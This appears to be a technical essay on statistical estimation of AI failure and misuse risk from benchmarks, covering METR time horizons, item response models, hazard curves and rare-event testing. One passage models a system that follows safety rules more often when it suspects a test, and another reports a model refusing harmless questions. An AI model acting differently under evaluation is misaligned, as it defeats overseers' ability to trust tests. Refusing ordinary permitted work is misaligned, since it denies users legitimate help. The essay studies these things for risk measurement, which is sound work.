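Even within software, length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a 2PL to results from several benchmarks and compared the difficulties with METR's human times. The fitted difficulty had a close linear relationship with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time. The R² is high partly because the tasks range from seconds to hours, so two tasks that both take an hour could still differ in difficulty.

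Nguyen and Fithian modeled the remaining differences explicitly. In their model, the difficulty of a task is the sum of three parts:

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

A family is a group of similar tasks, and f is a flexible curve. The family and task effects are remainders, like those in the explanatory models described earlier. To predict success on a new task of a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average the success probability over both remainders. This is the averaging formula with human time as the only recorded feature.

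The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for AI systems than a 3-minute one. A straight line through this stretch tends to underestimate the failure rate for the shorter tasks and overestimate it for the longer ones. On held-out task families, Nguyen and Fithian's two models outscored the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy, and the gains were largest for systems whose horizons fall in the flat stretch.

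How much the remainders matter for a failure probability is disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon, which a risk analyst needs, is the length at which the system succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks.

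The typical and marginal horizons coincide at 50%, because harder-than-average tasks cancel out easier ones, but they differ at 80%. If the remainders have a standard deviation of 2 logits, a system that fails a typical task 20% of the time fails about 30% of attempts overall. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of only 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss concludes that METR's figures describe typical tasks and overstate the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

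In comments on the post, people who work on METR's estimates objected that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the result should be closer to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that calling METR's figures typical was wrong, but doubted that they are truly marginal. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss counts errors in estimated human times as differences in difficulty, while the statistician used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

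This leaves the marginal 80% horizon very uncertain. But the objection to Moss shows another way to count difficulty twice. If an analyst takes the failure rate from METR's curve and then averages it over a further spread of difficulties, they count the same spread in both the slope and the average. The averaging formula requires the steeper curve for tasks of known difficulty.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

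METR's curve describes how failure increases from short tasks to long ones. Analysts have also tried to learn from it how the risk changes while a system works on a single task. Ord proposed the simplest answer, that each system has a constant hazard, which means a constant chance of failing per minute of human time. Its success probability then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

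P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon is the system's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares its success probability. The table compares this rule with METR's curve for a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 1.

| Human time | Failure probability, METR's curve | Failure probability, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 16% |
| 59 minutes | 50% | 50% |
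| 4 hours | 80% | 94% |

Ord judged by eye that the constant-hazard model fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter, and presented the idea as suggestive. The mechanism is also plausible, since a long task may consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and the systems may be bad at recovering from mistakes.

In February 2026, Ord changed this view after other researchers fitted more flexible curves that implied a falling hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new conclusion that the hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao shows that the data cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

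Suppose, for example, that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half four hours, and that the hazard is constant within every task.

| Task length | Success, 15-minute half-life | Success, 4-hour half-life | Success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 45 minutes | 12.5% | 88% | 50% |

The hazard in the last column appears to fall by about half only because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier kind of task. An analyst who sees only that column might conclude that the system fails in 27% of runs during the first 15 minutes, in 20% of the remaining runs during the next 15, and in 14% after that. Hidden difficulty distorts the apparent effect of task length here, as it did the effect of a missing tool.

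Zhao proves that a curve like METR's with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks whose hazard rises as the work goes on. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so their curves alone cannot show that the hazard falls.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 15-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard 30-minute task. In the example, both 15-minute runs succeed 58% of the time, the same as the success rate for a single 30-minute run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of a long task is riskier than the first, so the single run with the same success rate as the pair is less than 30 minutes long, and if the hazard falls, it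 is more than 30 minutes long.

In METR's data, the match usually comes at less than twice the length. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Zhao's own estimates point to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest systems in METR's older data. For these estimates, Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to rule out agreement caused by shared technical conditions. In the newer data, this comparison was possible for five of the strongest systems, and the estimates for three of them also pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs in the newer data but only tasks with measured human times, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest systems. The evidence for a rising hazard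 is therefore fragile, and the repeated runs provide no evidence of a falling one.

A deeper problem is that using tasks of different lengths to learn what happens within a task requires assuming that the first 15 minutes of a 30-minute task are as hard as a separate 15-minute task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and tested it with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

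Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued, so its failure rate on identical steps rose from 13% to 28%. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop between chains of 48 and 96 steps. In a further experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens.

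These experiments use a crossed design for length, which separates its effect from the difficulty of the steps much better than studies of naturally long prompts could. They used two fairly small models and one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not apply to agents that write software. If longer tasks usually come with longer inputs, human time already includes part of the effect of input length. An analyst who sets the difficulty from METR's curve and then adds a shift for a long input would count that part twice.

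When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after 24 steps and asked for the remaining 24 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level for short chains. A company could reduce risk by splitting long tasks in the same way, but only if it can verify the intermediate results.

### Risk models built on benchmark scores

An AI system can cause harm by succeeding as well as by failing, for example when someone uses it to plan a cyberattack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a method for such cases, developed at the organization SaferAI and applied to cyberattacks in a companion paper. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

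The method relies on experts to turn benchmark results into estimates. The researchers choose a benchmark for each quantity, order its tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. They then ask experts a question of this form: if this is the hardest task that the system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to it to develop a certain type of malware? Each expert gives a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. A simulation combines the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage. Murray and colleagues also describe an earlier paper that used similar questions to turn scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, into risk estimates.

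Asking experts makes sense because no benchmark contains real criminal groups or victims, and records of attacks with AI are still scarce. But there is little evidence that the experts' estimates are accurate. In one check, the researchers falsified 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot an altered estimate, but the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

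An item response model could improve the question to the experts. Murray and colleagues define the hardest task that a system can solve as one on which it succeeds more than nine times in ten, while it also solves all the easier tasks and mostly fails the harder ones. Few systems have such a sharp boundary. Under the Rasch model, a system that succeeds 90% of the time on one task still succeeds 77% of the time on a task one logit harder, and it fails more often than not only when a task is at least 2.2 logits harder. GPT-5 always solved some of METR's two-hour tasks and never solved others. With an item response model, the researchers could show the experts a realistic profile of success rates for each level of ability. If r(θ) is the experts' probability of an event given a system with ability θ, the estimate becomes:

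P(event) = ∫ r(θ) h(θ) dθ

The item response model could also replace the researchers' method of ordering tasks by difficulty. They define difficulty by success rates across a representative set of systems, but in practice a language model ranks most of the tasks from their descriptions and experts check the order. If enough systems have run the benchmark, difficulties estimated from a response matrix would measure difficulty as the researchers define it. The explanatory version of the item response model could adjust ability for the tools that attackers are likely to have.

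Shared ability also matters for the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has three steps, and experts are unsure whether a system is capable enough to help. If it is, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 10% of the time. If both cases are equally likely, each step has an average success rate of 50%, and a simulation that draws each step independently gives the whole attack a 12.5% chance of success. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid steps that depend on each other and remove steps that would count the same failure mechanism twice, but neither precaution removes the dependence that comes from uncertainty about a single system. The simulation would have to draw the system's ability once per run and use it for every step.

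Multiplying probabilities is valid when each one is conditional on the steps before it. Murray and colleagues cite a framework by Wisakanto and others that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if misuse occurs. That product is exact by definition, unlike a product of separately estimated condition factors.

Murray and colleagues' review of quantitative work on AI risk describes no analysis that takes its probabilities from an item response model. Their own method doesn't either, although its ordered tasks and success threshold come close to the idea. Such a model would cover only the link from benchmark results to a system's ability. Estimates of the number of attackers, their choice of targets and the damage would still have to come from other data or from experts.

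### From the test to real use

All these calculations assume that a system fails in real use as often as it would in a test with the same tasks and conditions. In logits, any difference between the two is one more shift, ω:

logit of P(failure in use) = b + δ(x) − θ + ω

Benchmark data contain only test runs, so we can't estimate ω from them, just as we couldn't estimate the effect of input length from a benchmark in which every input is long.

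Several findings suggest that ω is often positive. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR also reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six systems on actual work tasks at the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

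Newsroom America reports a similar result for two judgment-heavy tests in METR's latest update. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't give a single value for ω, because the tasks differ from ordinary benchmark tasks in both subject and realism. Part of the gap may therefore belong in the difficulty term or in a separate ability term.

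The time a person needs for a task can also differ between a test and the workplace. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own coding tasks to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An analyst who asks experienced employees how long a task takes would therefore underestimate its difficulty on METR's scale. With a slope of 1, underestimating human time by a factor of ten means underestimating the odds of failure by a factor of ten.

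The most direct remedy is to correct the prediction using a sample of real tasks. Suppose the model predicts a failure probability of 10% for each of 100 real tasks, and the system fails 20. The observed odds of failure are then 2.25 times the predicted odds, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.7. The prediction has to account for the conditions of those tasks. If the analyst compares the 20 failures with a prediction for short inputs and full tools, the correction will include the effects of long inputs and missing tools, and adding those effects later will count them twice.

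A system may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a system fails to follow a safety rule in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't, and it suspects one in 90% of test runs. The test then shows a failure rate of 1.4%. If the system never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is 5%.

An analyst could compare the test runs in which the system mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. But the system may mention tests mainly on certain kinds of task, so the comparison can confuse the effect of suspicion with that of task difficulty. The system may also suspect a test without mentioning it. A better design gives the system the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the system recognizes the second setting as a test every time, even this design can't show how it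 behaves when it suspects nothing.

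## Rare failures and the shape of the curve

Risk analyses often concern failures that happen once in a thousand or ten thousand attempts. SPAR-H starts from an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for actions, and a system that processes a million invoices a year will get 100 wrong even if it fails only once in 10,000. An item response model will estimate such rare failure rates, but nearly all its data come from tasks that systems fail much more often, so the estimate depends heavily on which curve the researchers chose.

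### Where the data run out

Most benchmarks exist to compare systems, and an item that every system passes is useless for that. Under the Rasch model, one attempt at an item with success probability P provides P × (1 − P) units of information about the system's ability. That is 0.25 for an item the system passes half the time and 0.0099 for one it passes 99% of the time. One attempt at the harder item therefore provides as much information as about 25 attempts at the easier one, or about 250 attempts at an item the system passes 99.9% of the time.

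An item that nobody fails also has no finite difficulty estimate, because a lower difficulty always fits the data slightly better. Researchers usually remove such items before fitting. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer. The models had answered most of these correctly, and many came from safety tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, kept only the 460 of 500 questions that some models passed and others failed.

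Discarding items that no system failed makes sense for ranking systems, but those items may be the ones most like a company's routine work. Putting them back does not give a failure rate for easy tasks, because the researchers selected them for having no failures. To get that rate, an analyst has to define "easy" before looking at the results and then count the failures.

### The choice of curve

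The earliest item response models used the cumulative normal curve. Researchers later switched to the logistic curve because it was easier to compute. The two curves almost coincide if the logistic version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by 1.702, a constant that *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT* attributes to Hailey. Their success probabilities then differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, but when failures are rare, their failure probabilities can still differ by a large factor.

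| Ability minus difficulty | Failure, normal curve | Failure, logistic curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 35 |

Ordinary benchmark data can't show which curve is right in the last row. Even at a gap of two units, reliably telling 2.3% from 3.2% takes about 2,000 attempts, assuming the analyst knows the abilities and difficulties exactly. In practice, the software estimates them from the same data, and its adjustments can mask part of the difference between the curves.

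Human task times lead to the same problem. Under the constant hazard that Ord first proposed, each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the time horizon by ten. Zhao cites a later analysis by Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

This formula adds a shape parameter κ to the constant-hazard formula for human time t and 50% horizon h. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, and Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading systems were between 0.6 and 0.9. A system with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task whatever the value of κ, but its failure probability on a one-minute task is 0.10% if κ is 1, 0.19% if it is 0.9, and 1.3% if it is 0.6.

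METR tried about ten alternatives to its logistic curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on held-out families of tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best, but several others, including the Weibull, did nearly as well. If these data barely distinguish the curves at 80% reliability, they can't be expected to distinguish them at 99.9%.

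METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with scoring errors on far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects higher-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but an analyst can't work out from a growth rate how often a system fails today.

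### A floor on failure

Under both the normal and logistic curves, the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get easier. An upper asymptote below 1 limits the success probability on an item, so the failure rate stays above a fixed minimum. The table compares the Rasch model with the same curve under an asymptote of 0.995. The system's ability starts eight logits above the item's difficulty, and a bad condition then adds one logit to the difficulty.

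| | Rasch model | Asymptote of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without the condition | 0.034% | 0.53% |
| Failure with the condition | 0.091% | 0.59% |
| Condition factor | 2.7 | 1.11 |

If the floor is real, an analyst who uses the Rasch model underestimates the base rate by a factor of 16 and overestimates the condition factor by more than a factor of two. Correcting only the base rate can make matters worse, even if the analyst works in logits. Suppose the analyst measures the 0.53% base rate directly, takes the one-logit effect from harder tasks, and applies it for three conditions. Multiplying the odds of failure by 2.72 three times gives a failure probability of 9.7%, when the true figure is 1.2%. The estimate is too high because nearly all the failures in the base rate come from the floor, and these conditions don't make those failures more common.

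A condition can also raise the floor on the failure rate. If one scan in 50 is unreadable, even a perfect system will fail on 2% of scanned documents. Estimating how scanning affects hard tasks would not reveal this.

Failures on easy tasks distort the rest of the curve too. METR found that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower. METR tested the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, making the model look worse on long tasks even though its record had improved.

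One of METR's alternative curves has a ceiling of 0.995, as in the example above. METR chose this value because some research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts, but it acknowledges that it did not consider the number carefully. The left end of METR's curve is also uncertain because its shortest tasks are of a different kind. Kwa and colleagues noted a jump in success rates between the set of tasks that take people less than a minute and the set of longer ones.

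### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, provides the best recent evidence on easy tasks. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the logic and intended difficulty. At least three of four people solved each original question, typically in about a minute. Eighteen AI models attempted every prompt six times without tools.

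The table shows results for five of the models. The middle column gives estimates of how often four attempts at the same prompt would all fail. The last column gives estimates of how often a model would fail at least once in 16 attempts at a family, four for each prompt.

| Model | One attempt fails | Four attempts at one prompt all fail | At least one failure in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
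| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 81.4% |

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel failed it, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots, and these figures are not base rates for everyday work. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting prompts, which means the weak spots of older models often persist in newer ones.

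Some of the failures are unrelated to difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, although the questions were harmless. Grading errors would also make a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 hard to detect. In an audit of the failures, an AI judge found that about 3% of the wrong answers, or roughly 0.3% of all attempts, were possibly correct or defensible.

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra fails depends almost entirely on the prompt. If every attempt at every prompt had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, four failures in a row on the same prompt would happen about once in four million times. The actual rate is 2.1%, so when this model fails a prompt once, it nearly always fails it again.

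Yet failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if the family makes no difference and 1 if all four prompts always share the same result. For the top 12 models, it was between 0.09 and 0.20. When one of these models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one of the four.

Different models tend to fail the same prompt. In families of prompt variants where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that prompt and 11 of 324 attempts at the other three.

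This is a problem for an analyst who wants to give each type of task a single difficulty. In the spatial family, a single difficulty would imply a failure rate of about 21% for all four prompts. The actual rate was 72% for one prompt and 3% for the rest, a gap of more than 4 logits between questions the researchers designed to be equally hard. This family is extreme, but the low correlations suggest that differences within families are generally large.

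The results support giving each prompt its own difficulty, as item response models do, because largely the same prompts are hard for different AI models. This helps only with prompts already in the benchmark. For a company's next document, the analyst has to average over possible difficulties, and the average can depend on a few unusually hard documents that the analyst could not identify from any description of the task type.

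The agreement may also be weaker for the strongest systems. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 12 language models' answers to commonsense questions and compared which questions each one failed. The weaker open-weight models failed largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the other models. This may be partly because short lists of failures have less room to overlap than long ones. Still, a difficulty estimated mostly from weak systems may poorly predict the rare failures of a strong one.

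Human difficulty is also a poor guide to how hard a question is for models. Across 19 types of question in *Humanity's First Exam*, the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects in a picture was easy for people and hard for the models.

The benchmark also shows how much a condition factor can vary between easy tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort raised the rate at which it failed at least once in a family from 2.5% to 44.9% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, a factor of 18. On vision tasks, the rate rose from 30.1% to 33.2%, a factor of 1.1. Extra reasoning prevents calculation slips but doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture, so the vision failures behave much like a floor for this condition.

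### Counting failures directly

The alternative to extrapolating a curve is to run the system on many easy tasks and count how often it fails. If the failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

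p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. If one trial fails, showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures.

A test that finds no failures can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the effect for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. If an analyst is unsure whether a system's rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, a test with no harmful answers shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

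The trials must also be independent draws from the real mix of tasks, which is harder to achieve than a large number of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra made 3,264 attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*, but repeating a prompt almost never changed its result, so the attempts provide little more information than 544 independent trials would. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns of the same problem with invoices, where repeated use of one supplier's template can make an estimate look much more certain than it is.

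The test software can also link trials. Ali asked whether a language model's errors on different questions tend to occur in the same runs. Ali found no detectable link in any of 12 experiments with a separate random seed for every answer, but found links in all three experiments in which the questions in a run shared a seed or a set of worked examples. An analyst who reuses one prompt template for 30,000 trials may learn little beyond the failure rate for that template.

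### When a model can save trials

Some methods reduce the number of trials without assuming the answer. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers programs for which other evidence covers all but a share w of the possible inputs, which reduces the number of trials from 3/p to 3w/p. Suppose 90% of a company's invoices pass through a check that catches every error. To show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the analyst needs to show only that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest, which takes 3,000 trials instead of 30,000.

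If we skip the same 27,000 trials because an item response model classifies 90% of the invoices as very easy, the near-zero failure rate for those invoices comes from the shape of the curve. The skipped trials are the ones that could have shown that the curve was wrong.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, save trials by a different method, called importance sampling. They alter a language model's internal activations to make it less safe, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration:

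estimated risk = average of [p(answer | original model) / p(answer | altered model)] × harm

Harm is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as 0.001. It will appear about 50 times in 500 samples, so the estimated harm rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000.

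The correction works because the researchers can calculate both probabilities for every answer. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question and found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. An item response model has no known ratio like this between failures on hard tasks and failures on easy ones.

The experiment also shows that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

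An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates of rare behavior depended strongly on the assumed distribution of prompts.

Statistical assumptions can also make estimates too cautious. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines a method that treats uncorrelated values inside a language model as if they were independent, and finds that it mainly overestimates the probability of rare events.

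A latent difficulty model is most useful for planning tests and for predicting failure rates within the range of the data. Suppose a system fails 50 of 1,000 tasks that researchers have made 3 logits harder. A Rasch model implies a failure rate of 0.26% on the ordinary versions. Adding a 0.5% floor on the failure rate raises that estimate to about 0.73%. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the analyst would expect about 3 failures without the floor and 7 with it, so a moderate number of direct tests would usually reveal a floor of that size.

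For a target of 1 in 10,000, the harder tasks can still show whether ordinary difficulty is likely to cause too many failures. But they can't rule out a floor of 1 in 5,000, because it would add almost nothing to the 50 failures. Only easy tasks can reveal a floor that low, and the analyst again needs tens of thousands of trials to find it. Results from different kinds of easy task can be pooled if they all share the same floor, but the spatial family in *Humanity's First Exam* shows how wrong that assumption can be, even for four versions of one question.
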